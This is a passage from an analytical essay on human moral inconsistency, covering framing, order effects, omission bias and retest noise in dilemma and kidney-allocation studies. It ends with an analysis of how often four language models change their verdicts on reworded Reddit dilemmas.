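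The evidence does not single out one of these explanations. Students who excused John's silence also tended to say that omissions don't cause outcomes, which fits the explanation about causes, though they may have said so to justify a verdict they had already reached. Spranca and colleagues found that people gave no extra credit for good results brought about by acting. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, found that the gap between acts and omissions shrank or reversed when the outcome was the better one, as the first explanation predicts. Attachment to the status quo cannot fully explain the preference for inaction, because Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, found that people still preferred inaction in scenarios where things would change unless someone acted.

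The tennis result is a doubtful example of moral inconsistency. If a student reads both endings together, rates one as worse and explains why, the student evidently thinks the difference matters. Spranca and colleagues call the pattern a bias anyway, because they define bias as thinking that keeps people from achieving their goals, even if those people would stand by it after reflection.

The inconsistency is clearer when the order of the cases affects whether people distinguish acts from omissions at all. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) lists a comparison by Haidt and Baron (1996) in which 80% of people judged an act worse than the matching omission if they read the omission first, but only 50% did if they read the act first.

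The direction of this order effect depends on the case. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared taking a life-saving item from someone with failing to give them one. When the item was oxygen, 17% of philosophers rated the two as equally bad if they read about taking first, and 29% did if they read about not giving first. When the item was a life vest, the figures were 38% and 25%, so the order had the opposite effect. Lay people and other academics showed the same reversal. These groups share the order effect, but it works like a wording effect specific to each case rather than a bias across cases.

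### Why one trolley case moves another

In Push, the best-known variant of the trolley problem, the only way to save the group is to push a heavy person off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley in the original case, Switch, but disapprove of pushing.

On a scale where 7 is extremely bad, participants in the 2015 study rated Switch 3.2 on average when they read it first and 4.2 when they had just read about someone killing a person to stop the trolley. Order affected Push much less, with an average of 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 after Switch. Order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. When Switch came first, 24% rated the two as equally bad, compared with 45% when Push came first.

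Some philosophers had argued that we can learn little about professionals' trained intuitions from experiments on lay people, an argument that Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the expertise defence. These results are strong evidence against it, at least for trolley cases. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated a pair of cases as equally bad when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. The other philosophers shifted less, from 42% to 52%, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

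Reading Push first changes judgments of Switch more than reading Switch first changes judgments of Push. If people only wanted to treat similar cases alike, the two effects should be equal. Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, explain the imbalance by how each action causes its results. In Switch, diverting the trolley saves the group and kills one person through separate chains of events. If the trolley broke down on the side track before reaching the person, the group would still be safe. Readers can therefore think of the action as saving or as killing. In Push, the person's death is the means of saving the others, so readers can't think about the rescue without thinking about the killing. People who have just read Push are thinking about killing and can easily see Switch the same way. Reading Switch first makes people think about saving, but this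 affects their view of Push less because the rescue in Push depends on the killing.

In a third case, PosPush, a bystander shoves three people off the track, and the trolley runs on and kills one person further down. Because the rescue comes first, this theory predicts that people will see the action as saving lives, regardless of what they have read before. The table shows average approval of the action on a scale from 1 (certainly not) to 6 (certainly yes).

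| Case | Case paired with it | Approval when read first | Approval when read second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Push | 4.40 | 3.51 |
| Push | Switch | 2.40 | 2.45 |
| Switch | PosPush | 4.28 | 4.69 |
| PosPush | Switch | 4.87 | 4.75 |
| Push | PosPush | 2.08 | 2.20 |
| PosPush | Push | 4.27 | 4.34 |
| Switch, saving 1,000 | Push, saving 1,000 | 4.94 | 3.66 |
| Push, saving 1,000 | Switch, saving 1,000 | 3.08 | 3.37 |

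The pairing of Push with PosPush is the most useful for choosing between theories. Approval of the two differs by more than two points, yet judging one first doesn't change approval of the other. If Push upset people and the feeling carried over to the next case, it should have lowered approval of PosPush. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had proposed that people want to be consistent and follow their stronger intuition. That account fits this result only if intuitions about PosPush are also strong.

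The version with 1,000 lives tests whether people change the verdicts they are least sure of. Saving more people moved ratings of Push close to the middle of the scale and ratings of Switch nearer the top. If people do change their least certain verdicts, Switch should now have affected ratings of Push, but it didn't. However, Wiegmann and Waldmann inferred confidence from how extreme the ratings were and did not ask people how sure they felt.

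Other parts of the theory have weaker support. The rise in approval of Switch after PosPush is significant only by a lenient one-sided test. In another experiment, people rated Switch as more like killing and less like saving after reading Push. The theory predicts this, but they may have rated it that way because they already disapproved of it. However, the lopsided pattern also appeared in stories about a fire, a shark and poisonous fumes, so it isn't limited to trolley stories.

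The theory predicts that judging Switch first will not change approval of Push, which is probably too strong. In the table, approval of Push is slightly higher whenever it comes second. None of these increases is statistically significant by itself, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman, with about 700 ratings of Push, detected a small shift in the same direction.

### How large are the shifts?

McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments (49,564 participants) that compared positive and negative descriptions of the same moral choice. When different people read the two versions, their answers differed by 0.50 standard deviations on average. A shift of this size would turn a 50–50 split on one version into a split of about 69–31 on the other. Tversky and Kahneman's original result is a shift of about 1.4 standard deviations.

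The published average is probably too high, because researchers and journals are less likely to publish small studies that find weak effects. McDonald and colleagues found few such studies, and suspiciously many results that only just reached statistical significance. When they added 93 hypothetical missing results to even out the pattern, the average fell to 0.22, which would turn a 50–50 split into about 59–41.

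This correction assumes that missing studies account for the whole imbalance, so 0.22 is a rough figure. It is also an average over many scenarios. The disease problem seems to have a much stronger effect, since the shift in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's large sample was more than one standard deviation.

The shifts mostly went the same way. McDonald and colleagues scored a result as positive if it followed Tversky and Kahneman's pattern, and estimated how much the true effect varied between studies. If the true effects follow a bell curve centered on 0.50, about 94% of them are positive. However, in one of their breakdowns, 207 of 243 measured effects came from the disease problem or a close variant, so the agreement is largely among studies of one type of case. The original problem and its variants each averaged a little over 0.5. Everything except the original, including the variants, averaged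 0.46, which implies that the few dozen effects from other scenarios averaged less, perhaps around 0.3.

The size of a shift can also be expressed as a share of the variation in people's answers. With two groups of equal size, a difference of d standard deviations accounts for

d² / (d² + 4)

of the total variance. This is about 6% for a shift of 0.50 and about 1% for a shift of 0.22. The remainder is not all noise, because it also includes lasting disagreements between people, which only retest studies can separate out.

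Demaree-Cotton asked how many moral verdicts depend on how a case is framed. One of her examples, from Haidt and Baron, is about a man who lies to a buyer about a defect in his car. Lying to a friend was judged worse than lying to a stranger by 88% of people who read the stranger version first and 66% of those who read the friend version first. She concludes from this 22-point difference that the order left 78% of the verdicts unaffected. Across about thirty significant framing effects, most of them order effects, the unaffected share averaged about 80%.

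However, subtracting one percentage from the other gives only a minimum. In the car example, the true figure could be as high as 46% if the 12% who saw no difference in one order and the 34% who saw none in the other were entirely different people. McDonald and colleagues similarly criticize the subtraction for hiding differences between people.

Demaree-Cotton also left out non-significant results, and including them would have raised her estimate of stability. She excluded Tversky and Kahneman's problem, which would have lowered the estimate, because it asks which programme people favour rather than which is morally right. McDonald and colleagues based much of their analysis on that problem, which partly explains why they judge people to be less reliable than she does.

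### Effects that shrank

Some psychologists have reported that bad smells or dirty surroundings make people's moral judgments harsher. In 2015, Landy and Goodwin pooled the studies on disgust and, according to McDonald and colleagues, found a weaker effect than many moral psychologists claim. The direction of the effect may also vary. Schwitzgebel and Cushman describe an experiment by Tobia, Chapman and Stich in which the smell of a cleaning product affected philosophers and non-philosophers about equally, but in different directions. A general link between cleanliness and moral judgment should move both groups the same way.

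An order effect on support for moral principles also failed to replicate. In their 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving others. Of the philosophers who had read the side-effect cases first, 62% supported the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read the other cases first. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%. The order effect on the trolley cases did replicate, so judgments about particular cases may be easier to change than principles.

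### Does everyone shift?

A change in the average doesn't show that each person changed. In Wiegmann and Waldmann's first experiment, approval of Switch was 0.89 points lower after Push. This would happen if everyone became 0.89 points harsher, but also if about 30% of people became three points harsher and the rest didn't change. Demaree-Cotton raises the same question about her own figure. If framing determines a fifth of verdicts, every person might be vulnerable a fifth of the time, or a fifth of people might be vulnerable every time. Based on research on non-moral choices, she suspects the truth lies in between.

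Only 19 of the 109 articles that McDonald and colleagues analysed gave both wordings to the same people, and in that design the first answer influences the second. Participants in the 2015 study saw one story about people saved and another about deaths, and their answers to whichever came second were closer to an even split. Someone who has just chosen the safe programme may choose it again to be consistent, and so appear less susceptible to wording than they are.

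The same change in wording can also shift different groups' judgments in opposite directions. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich, whose 2013 results Demaree-Cotton tabulates, used a dilemma in which someone can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among non-philosophers, 19% said that shooting was obligatory when the person deciding was "you", and 53% when he was "Jim". Among philosophers, the figures were 36% and 9%. In a sample with equal numbers of each group, the averages would be about 28% for "you" and 31% for "Jim", which would hide both shifts.

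### Are the shifts errors?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2021 meta-analysis, has used framing effects to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. He argues that a way of forming beliefs is unreliable if it often gives conflicting verdicts on equivalent descriptions, because those verdicts can't both be right. He concludes that people who know about framing effects should not trust their moral intuitions without independent support.

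Demaree-Cotton replies that framing effects would have to decide verdicts often to make moral beliefs unjustified, and Sinnott-Armstrong never estimated how often they do. He suggests that a belief is unjustified if its chance of error is as high as 45%, but she estimates that only about 20% of verdicts depend on the frame. Framing would make only about half of those wrong, or 10% of all verdicts, because a yes-or-no verdict that depends on which of two equally common descriptions a person happens to hear will be right half the time. The other 80% of verdicts are consistent across frames, but may be wrong for other reasons.

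She adds that experimenters tend to use strange and difficult dilemmas, on which few people hold firm views. Outside ethics, framing has less effect on strongly held attitudes than on weakly held ones. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau has said that no change of wording or context would shake his belief that it is wrong to torture a child, and these experiments provide no evidence against that.

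An everyday judgment may be exposed to several frames at once. If each of three frames had an independent 20% chance of deciding a verdict, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges the problem and notes that nobody had studied how frames combine. McDonald and colleagues argue that the tolerable rate of error depends on the stakes, and that moral mistakes can turn friends into enemies. No experiment can settle this part of the dispute, because it is about how much reliability to demand.

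Another reply is that the descriptions are not equivalent. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the safe programme is better in the "saved" version, so preferring it there is rational. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the words mean the same whichever story comes first, so the shift should have been just as large in the second story. They also argue that experts should have known the numbers were meant to be exact. Their evidence weakens Mandel's explanation but doesn't eliminate it, because people's wish to be consistent with their first answer could have hidden part of the effect.

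Some other supposed framing effects probably reflect a difference in meaning. *Wording effects in moral judgments* (O'Hara et al., 2010) found that people were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". The words aren't synonyms, so a person can consistently apply one and not another. Demaree-Cotton makes a similar point about "you" and "Jim", since people know far more about their own motives and abilities than about a stranger's, and these can be morally relevant.

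Order effects are harder to excuse, though people who read Push first may notice that the bystander in Switch also kills someone, and judge Switch more harshly for that reason. Their judgment may be better informed than that of people who read Switch first and answered without this prompt. An experiment could test this by letting people revise both answers at the end. The order effect should disappear if it arises only because some people get the information late. If it persisted, people with the same information would still be reaching different verdicts because of the order in which they received it.

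Omission bias is the most disputed of these biases. Spranca and colleagues rely on the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's argument that acts and omissions differ mainly in how many ways a person could have produced the result. John has only a few ways to recommend the dressing but countless ways to avoid mentioning the pepper, and that number seems morally irrelevant. Philosophers who defend the distinction point to cases where killing seems clearly worse than letting die. Spranca and colleagues reply that such cases often differ in other ways too, and that the intuitions behind them may be products of the bias. But a defender can reasonably refuse to discard an intuition just because a psychologist has classified it as a bias.

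Much depends on what people consider relevant, so it would help to know whether those opinions are stable. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* (Andow, 2018) tested whether the order of cases changes people's verdicts and their views about which features of a case matter. *Intuitions about moral relevance* (Dabbagh) reports that the order did not affect people's views about relevance. If that holds more widely, people's statements about what matters are a safer standard for judging their inconsistency than any single verdict.

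## How much of human moral inconsistency is noise?

Framing effects of typical size explain only a few per cent of the variation in people's moral verdicts. Retest studies show how much of the rest is occasion noise by giving the same people the same cases again, unchanged.

### The same dilemma a week later

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2023), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, to judge six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, someone could cause one person's death to save five others. Participants rated the action from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), with 4 labelled "neither". The second time, the researchers changed only the characters' names, to make people less likely to recognise the stories.

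| Dilemma | Ratings that changed | Ratings that crossed the midpoint | Correlation between the two sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | 30% | 8% | 0.61 |
| Footbridge (Push) | 48% | 10% | 0.72 |
| Baby | 51% | 12% | 0.74 |
| Shark | 55% | 16% | 0.62 |
| Expedition | 55% | 16% | 0.66 |
| Gas | 56% | 20% | 0.55 |

On average, 49% of ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, meaning that the person switched between "should" and "should not". The ratings that crossed moved by 3.6 points on average, so many of these reversals were larger than a slight shift across the midpoint. Another 11% of ratings moved to or from "neither".

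The correlations between the two sessions averaged 0.66, so about a third of the variation in ratings of a dilemma did not last a week. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same positions relative to one another, and 0 would mean that ratings in the first session did not help predict those in the second. A correlation also depends on how much people differ from one another. Transplant had the fewest reversals but a below-average correlation, probably because most people gave it similar ratings.

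Demaree-Cotton asked whether everyone is vulnerable to framing some of the time or a few people are vulnerable all of the time. The same question applies to noise. If every verdict had an independent 14% chance of reversing, about 40% of participants would reverse none of their six verdicts, 40% would reverse one and 16% would reverse two. The actual figures were 46%, 33% and 16%. Reversals were only slightly more concentrated among certain participants than chance would predict, so a small group of careless participants can't explain them.

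People might also have thought about the dilemmas during the week and changed their minds for good reasons. To test this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited everyone back for a third session after another week, and analysed 241 of them. Ratings that had crossed the midpoint between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of crossing it again. Since 12% of all ratings crossed in the second interval, this implies that roughly a third of those that had crossed before did so again, compared with 9% of the others.

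Crossing a second time means going back to the original side. If a person approves with a fixed probability p each time, and disapproves with probability q, the chance of a reversal between two sessions is 2pq. The chance of a reversal followed by a return is pqp + qpq, which equals pq because p + q = 1. So if reversals were pure noise, half of the reversed verdicts should switch back, whatever the value of p, whereas very few should if they were considered changes of mind. The observed share, a third, is closer to a half than to zero, which suggests that most of the reversals were noise and some were lasting changes. The estimate is rough, partly because it ignores answers of "neither".

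Other results fit this reading. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their minds, and these people accounted for about 19% of the reversals. Open-mindedness did not predict who would reverse a verdict. Ratings that stayed on the same side of the midpoint moved towards the extremes only 45% of the time, so people did not simply become more confident.

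In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, Helzer and colleagues (2017) had earlier tested 122 adults in two sessions and also found a correlation of 0.66, but for each person's average over five dilemmas. Averaging should cancel some of the noise in single answers, so their participants were probably less consistent on individual dilemmas than Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's.

Although dilemmas about killing one person to save five are unusual, people's answers to them may be about as stable as their answers to other moral questions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite retest correlations of about 0.5 to 0.8 for two general questionnaires about moral values. The questionnaire scores combine several answers, so answers to a single item could be less stable than answers to a single dilemma.

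Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman (2018), in *Is utilitarian sacrifice becoming more morally permissible?*, asked a panel to judge several dilemmas again after eight years and found no overall change. This rules out a large shared drift as people age, but individuals could have changed their views in opposite directions without changing the average.

### Which patient should get the kidney?

A study with two sessions has only one chance to observe a person changing a verdict. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, used up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants chose which patient in each of 60 fictional pairs should receive the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, sometimes with the patients' sides of the screen swapped and their details in a different order.

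The researchers analysed answers from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. They measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched their usual choice. In the second study, stability was about 99% on three easy pairs, where nearly everyone favoured the same patient, and 86–88% on three hard pairs, where participants disagreed. The hard pairs in the first study were somewhat easier, with stability of 90–95%.

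These figures have to be converted to flip rates. Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The average flip rate was a little lower because some people hardly ever changed their answers while others were close to an even split. Allowing for the reported spread between people, it was about 17–21% on the hard pairs and 1–2% on the easy ones. The hard kidney choices were therefore about as unstable as Gas, the least stable of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's dilemmas.

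Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the inconsistency. In the second study, participants were asked to confirm each choice or go back, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. They were also slower when they departed from their usual choice. On one hard pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual ones.

A better explanation is that the patients were close to a tie. Suppose a participant gives each patient a score based on years of life gained, time on the waiting list and so on, and the scores vary a little from day to day. This variation will reverse the choice only when the two scores are close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how heavily each participant weighted each detail, and found that participants' choices were less stable when their own weights gave the patients similar scores. This is somewhat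 circular, because the weights were estimated partly from the same unstable answers.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, avoided that problem by estimating the weights only from pairs that did not repeat. It covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Depending on the pair, participants departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time. They were most stable when seven of the eight details favoured the same patient, and again less stable when their own weights rated the two patients nearly equally. These rates may be too low for people in general, because 1,410 people started, and those who kept returning and passed the attention checks were probably more careful than the rest.

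Keswani and colleagues argue that this instability is "not just 'random noise'", because it depends on how hard a choice is, how many details a person considers and how long the person takes. But difficulty predicts when people will change their answers, without predicting which patient they will switch to. Changes with no common direction are still noise, even if we can predict how often they will happen.

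Some of their other evidence points to something besides noise. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and the models for the same person agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Random errors alone would not produce this trend. Some participants also relied more and more on the detail that mattered most to them. The choices alone can't show whether these participants had worked out what they believed or were tired and looking for a shortcut.

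### A noisy answer or a changing preference?

Moral judgments can be noisy because a person has a fixed moral ranking but sometimes gives answers that don't match it, or because the ranking itself varies. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (Regenwetter et al., 2025) compared these possibilities by testing whether people's choices were transitive. Transitivity requires that someone who thinks cheating is worse than lying, and lying worse than gossiping, also thinks cheating is worse than gossiping.

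*Psychological “Noise” May Reveal More About Human Thought Than Expected*, from Neuroscience News, describes a 2025 study in which 28 people from the area around Urbana-Champaign, Illinois, read 126 short moral vignettes and chose which of two options was worse in each. One circle in a participant's choices would not prove that they had circular, or intransitive, preferences, because a single slip can create a circle. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, had made a related objection to a brain study that scored people on an index of intransitivity without any model of how variable choices arise. The 2025 study therefore tested three models of choice that all assume transitive preferences but allow different kinds of noise.

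The weak utility model assumes that a person has one fixed ranking of acts and chooses the higher-ranked act more than half of the time. Errors can be very common as long as they stay below 50%. A stricter version keeps the fixed ranking but allows far fewer errors. The random utility model drops the fixed ranking. A person's ranking may change from one moment to the next, but each ranking is transitive and the person answers according to the one they hold at the time.

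The weak and random models can disagree about the same choices. Write P(A, B) for the probability that a person calls A worse than B. Under the random utility model,

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1

an inequality that *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* gives for a model of this kind. It holds because any ranking that puts A above B and B above C must put A above C. If P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both 0.9, the two comparisons must come out that way together at least 80% of the time, so P(A, C) can't be below 0.8. A value of 0.6 would break the rule, yet the weak utility model would allow it, since all three probabilities are above one half. If instead the first two probabilities are 0.7 and P(A, C) is 0.4, the random utility model allows the pattern and the weak utility model does not, because the majority choices form a circle.

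All 28 people's choices were consistent with both the weak and the random utility models. The strict version did poorly, so rare slips around a fixed ranking can't explain the variation. A further statistical comparison favoured the random utility model. On this evidence, much of the noise lies in what people think at the moment they answer. The kidney study supports this, since participants who departed from their usual choice almost always confirmed the new choice.

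Passing these tests means more when a person compares more acts. With three acts, six of the eight possible patterns of majority choice contain no circle, so a random pattern would satisfy the weak utility model 75% of the time. With five acts, the figure falls to 12%. Detecting small violations also takes a lot of data, and 28 people from one area are a narrow sample.

Two people can both have transitive rankings that are exact opposites, so the result doesn't suggest that people share a set of moral principles, although Neuroscience News interprets it that way. Regenwetter and colleagues also stress how much their participants differed.

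### Disagreement between judges

On the three hard pairs of kidney patients, people disagreed with each other more often than with themselves. On one pair, 53% of all choices went to one patient and 47% to the other. Two answers from different people would therefore differ about half of the time, compared with about 20% for two answers from the same person. So roughly 40% of the variation on that pair was occasion noise, and the other 60% came from lasting differences between people. The shares were similar on the other two hard pairs.

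Boerstler and colleagues used statistical models to predict what each participant would choose for every possible pair of patients. Models fitted to different sessions of the same person predicted the same choice for 80–81% of pairs, compared with 73–75% for models of different people. One person's choices in different sessions thus seem only slightly more alike than the choices of different people.

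The true gap is probably wider, because some of the apparent self-disagreement comes from the method. The researchers fitted each within-person model to a single session of 60 choices but each between-person model to all of someone's sessions, so the within-person models contain more estimation error. When they applied the same method to an artificial judge that followed one rule perfectly, the judge agreed with itself on only 88% of pairs.

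People choosing between two patients can't be more or less severe, so lasting disagreement about the choice is all pattern noise, if it is noise at all. Level noise is easier to see when judges must name an amount. In a 1998 study of punitive damages, which courts award to punish a wrongdoer, Kahneman, David Schkade and Sunstein found that people largely agreed about how outrageous a defendant's conduct was, but their dollar awards varied widely. A likely reason is that a dollar scale has no natural upper limit. Two equally outraged jurors can disagree about whether that much outrage warrants a hundred thousand dollars or ten million.

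We can infer little about the jurors' moral views from this kind of scatter, because two jurors may agree entirely about which cases are worse even if one always awards ten times as much as the other. Differences in how people turn a feeling into a number cannot explain the gap between strict and lenient American asylum judges, who decide only whether to admit or refuse an applicant.

One could also deny that this sort of disagreement is an error. One person may give the kidney to the patient with more children because she cares about dependants, while another gives it to the patient with more years to gain. Both positions are defensible, and most moral theories allow some variation in how people weigh these factors.

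The pluralist is right that calling all disagreement noise would treat reasonable differences in values as mistakes. But an asylum seeker can accept that two judges both hold reasonable views and still object to random assignment deciding which view applies. That objection is to the institution and doesn't show that either judge is inconsistent. A measure of individual inconsistency should exclude the 60% of variation that persists and count only the 40% that changes from one occasion to the next.

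### When a change of verdict is not a mistake

Even when one person's answer changes, their moral views may not have. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a participant who considers two patients equally deserving could choose either, and could choose differently next time. Forced choices hide this because participants can't report a tie.

Indifference is a weaker explanation for the reversed verdicts on the dilemmas. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's scale had a midpoint labelled "neither", which people with no preference could have used. The participants who reversed their verdicts instead moved from one side of the midpoint to the other, often by several points.

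People may also be working out their views as they answer. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), interviewers asked people to explain their choices about who should receive a kidney. Four changed their minds about whether a detail was relevant while they were giving their reasons. Two did so about dependants, and another began to treat the hours a patient could work after the transplant as a sign of quality of life. Their later answers may be better than their earlier ones, and averaging the two as if the difference were error could discard that improvement.

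Psychologists who study noise outside ethics go further. Joakim Sundh and colleagues, whose work Neuroscience News describes, argue that different mental processes leave different patterns of noise, so researchers can use the scatter to infer how someone reached a judgment. Adam Sanborn and colleagues call noise an essential feature of thinking that helps people cope with problems too complex to analyse exactly. Both claims may be true of moral judgment, and moral judgments are least stable in close calls, so their scatter does carry some information. But even if variability helps doctors think, it can still harm patients, for example when one misses out on a kidney because the doctor's ranking changed overnight.

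The third session gives some indication of how often these defences apply. A reason that someone discovers by reflecting should still seem like a reason a week later, but a large minority of the reversed verdicts had already changed back to the original.

### Noise and shared effects compared

We can compare the retest studies with the framing experiments by calculating what share of the variation in single judgments each source of inconsistency explains.

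| Source of variation | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Average framing effect, adjusted for missing studies | 1% |
| Average framing effect, as published | 6% |
| Tversky and Kahneman's original disease problem | 25% |
| Week-to-week changes in dilemma ratings | 26–34% |
| Session-to-session changes in hard kidney choices | 40–45% |

The lower figure for dilemma ratings comes from the second and third sessions, when answers had become a little steadier. People hardly ever changed their answers on easy kidney choices, so the high figures apply to cases people find difficult.

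On difficult cases, occasion noise therefore seems several times larger than a typical framing effect, and at least as large as the most famous one. The raw percentages are not directly comparable, because Demaree-Cotton's estimate that framing determines about 20% of verdicts measures a net shift, whereas Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's 14% counts every reversal. When verdicts are split about evenly, a net shift of 20 points explains only 4% of the variation in them, while a reversal rate of 14% implies that at least 28% of it is occasion noise.

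The scale measures how far each source spreads single judgments apart, but not how much it affects collective outcomes. A shift that moves everyone the same way can change the result of a vote or a policy even if it accounts for a small share of the variation, while reversals in opposite directions mostly cancel out.

The studies also used different cases. Most of the framing evidence comes from the disease problem and its variants, which the retest studies did not include. Some apparent noise may be bias with an unrecorded cause, such as tiredness or which side of the screen a patient appeared on. Participants who remembered their earlier answers may have repeated them, which would make the noise look smaller than it is.

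Most framing experiments show each person only one wording, so they miss shifts that cancel out between people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue for this reason that such experiments can't accurately measure the extent of framing effects by themselves, and they gave both wordings to the same people. That design still needs a retest as a baseline. To measure both bias and noise, researchers would have to ask the same people to judge each wording at least twice.

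## Is a language model's sensitivity to wording random?

That design is easy to use with language models, because nothing carries over from one session to the next. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva partly followed it. They gave each of their Reddit dilemmas to four models three times, then gave the same models eleven altered versions of every dilemma once, which produced 129,156 verdicts on altered text. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all from 2024 or the first half of 2025. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was to blame, or that more information was needed.

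### Edits that should not matter

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the altered versions. Three were surface edits that cut a sentence of background, changed a trivial detail, or added a remark, for example that the day was unusually warm. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the resulting 7.5% flip rate is within the noise because it falls inside the 4–13% baseline.

The two figures don't measure the same thing. The 4–13% counts a dilemma whenever three runs fail to agree, whereas the 7.5% compares one new verdict with one reference verdict, the majority of those three runs. Suppose a model is torn between two verdicts and gives the rarer one with probability p. Then

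chance that three runs do not all agree = 3p(1 − p)

chance that a new run departs from the majority of three = p(1 − p) × [1 + 4p(1 − p)]

The second formula gives the flip rate to expect when an edit has no effect. It is about a third of the published baseline for a model that rarely wavers, and two-thirds for one that is evenly split. (The share can be slightly higher if the model wavers between three verdicts or more.)

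| Model | Published baseline | Flips to expect by chance | Flips after surface edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% |

DeepSeek is the only model whose flips could all be noise. GPT-4.1 and Claude flip more often than even their uncorrected baselines. Pooling the models hides this because DeepSeek's large baseline offsets GPT-4.1's small one.

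GPT-4.1 nearly always repeats its verdict when nothing changes, so most verdicts that an edit reversed would probably stay reversed in a second run of the edited dilemma. Nobody tested this, but by this reasoning most of GPT-4.1's flips are wording effects and most of DeepSeek's are occasion noise. A few flips may be responses to real differences between the versions, since one reviewer of 100 altered dilemmas noticed unintended changes in 19, and another noticed them in 8.

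The wording effects seem to be mostly case-specific. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the changes as largely symmetric, with no systematic shift of blame. They don't give separate counts for surface edits, but subtracting the other alterations from their totals leaves 490 reversals that cleared the narrator and 239 that went against the narrator. More reversals favored the narrator, but the difference is less than 1% of the verdicts on edited text.

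The models changed their verdicts most often on close calls. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked each model about 200 of the dilemmas fifteen times and measured how widely its verdicts spread. They predict that an alteration of any kind will change 15–25% of verdicts on dilemmas where a model nearly always gave the same answer, and 35–55% where its answers were clearly divided. Spread correlated positively with how often verdicts changed in all four models, although the paper's summary puts the correlation at 0.37–0.71 and its main text at 0.23–0.49. Part of the correlation arises because a model with divided verdicts changes them more often by chance. The rest resembles the kidney studies, in which people changed their minds mainly when they rated two patients about equally.

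### A new narrator and a new question

Retelling the story from another point of view changed 27.3% of verdicts when the new version was in a neutral third person and 21.3% when it was in the first person without the forum's slang. Both figures are far higher than noise could produce, but the retelling may not be the whole cause.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the answer labels. The models judged the original posts using the forum's own verdicts, such as "You're the Asshole", but judged the retold posts using labels about who was "at fault". A person can be at fault in a quarrel without being an asshole, just as people will call some acts "wrong" but not "blameworthy", so a model that applied both terms consistently would still have flipped in this test. The study didn't test the original posts with the new labels, so it can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the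 retelling.

The direction of the changes doesn't settle whether they were random. Among verdicts that reversed, 1,852 went against the narrator and 1,254 in the narrator's favour, as one would expect if "at fault" is the easier charge to prove. But the models had cleared the narrator in most of the original posts, so random reversals would also have gone against the narrator more often. Across all eleven alterations, the models also shifted in different directions, which looks more like individual biases than a shared one. GPT-4.1 blamed no one less often and the other party more often, while DeepSeek blamed everyone more often.

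### Sentences that take sides

The remaining six alterations each added a sentence meant to sway the judge, and together they changed 10.8% of verdicts. Three were meant to count against the narrator, who expressed guilt, said that friends disapproved, or admitted having done this sort of thing before. The other three were meant to help the narrator, who claimed innocence, said that friends approved, or said that the other party always behaves this way.

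Comparing opposite cues in the same stories is a fair test of whether a cue's direction matters, because any general tendency towards blame affects both. Reversals went against the narrator 76% of the time after cues meant to hurt the narrator's case, and 60% of the time after cues meant to help it. The models therefore responded to the content of the cues. Each model changed a similar share of its verdicts (10.0–12.1%).

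Claims of innocence were meant to help the narrator, but they raised the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, a man had asked his girlfriend whether she was sure she wanted tea with caffeine, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one in the original post, but three blamed him when "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question.

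These shifts are systematic, but they count as bias only if the added sentences are morally irrelevant. An admitted habit is evidence about character, and friends who know both people may have noticed something relevant. Blaming a man for saying he did nothing wrong is harder to justify, since innocent and guilty people both say it.

### How the researcher asks

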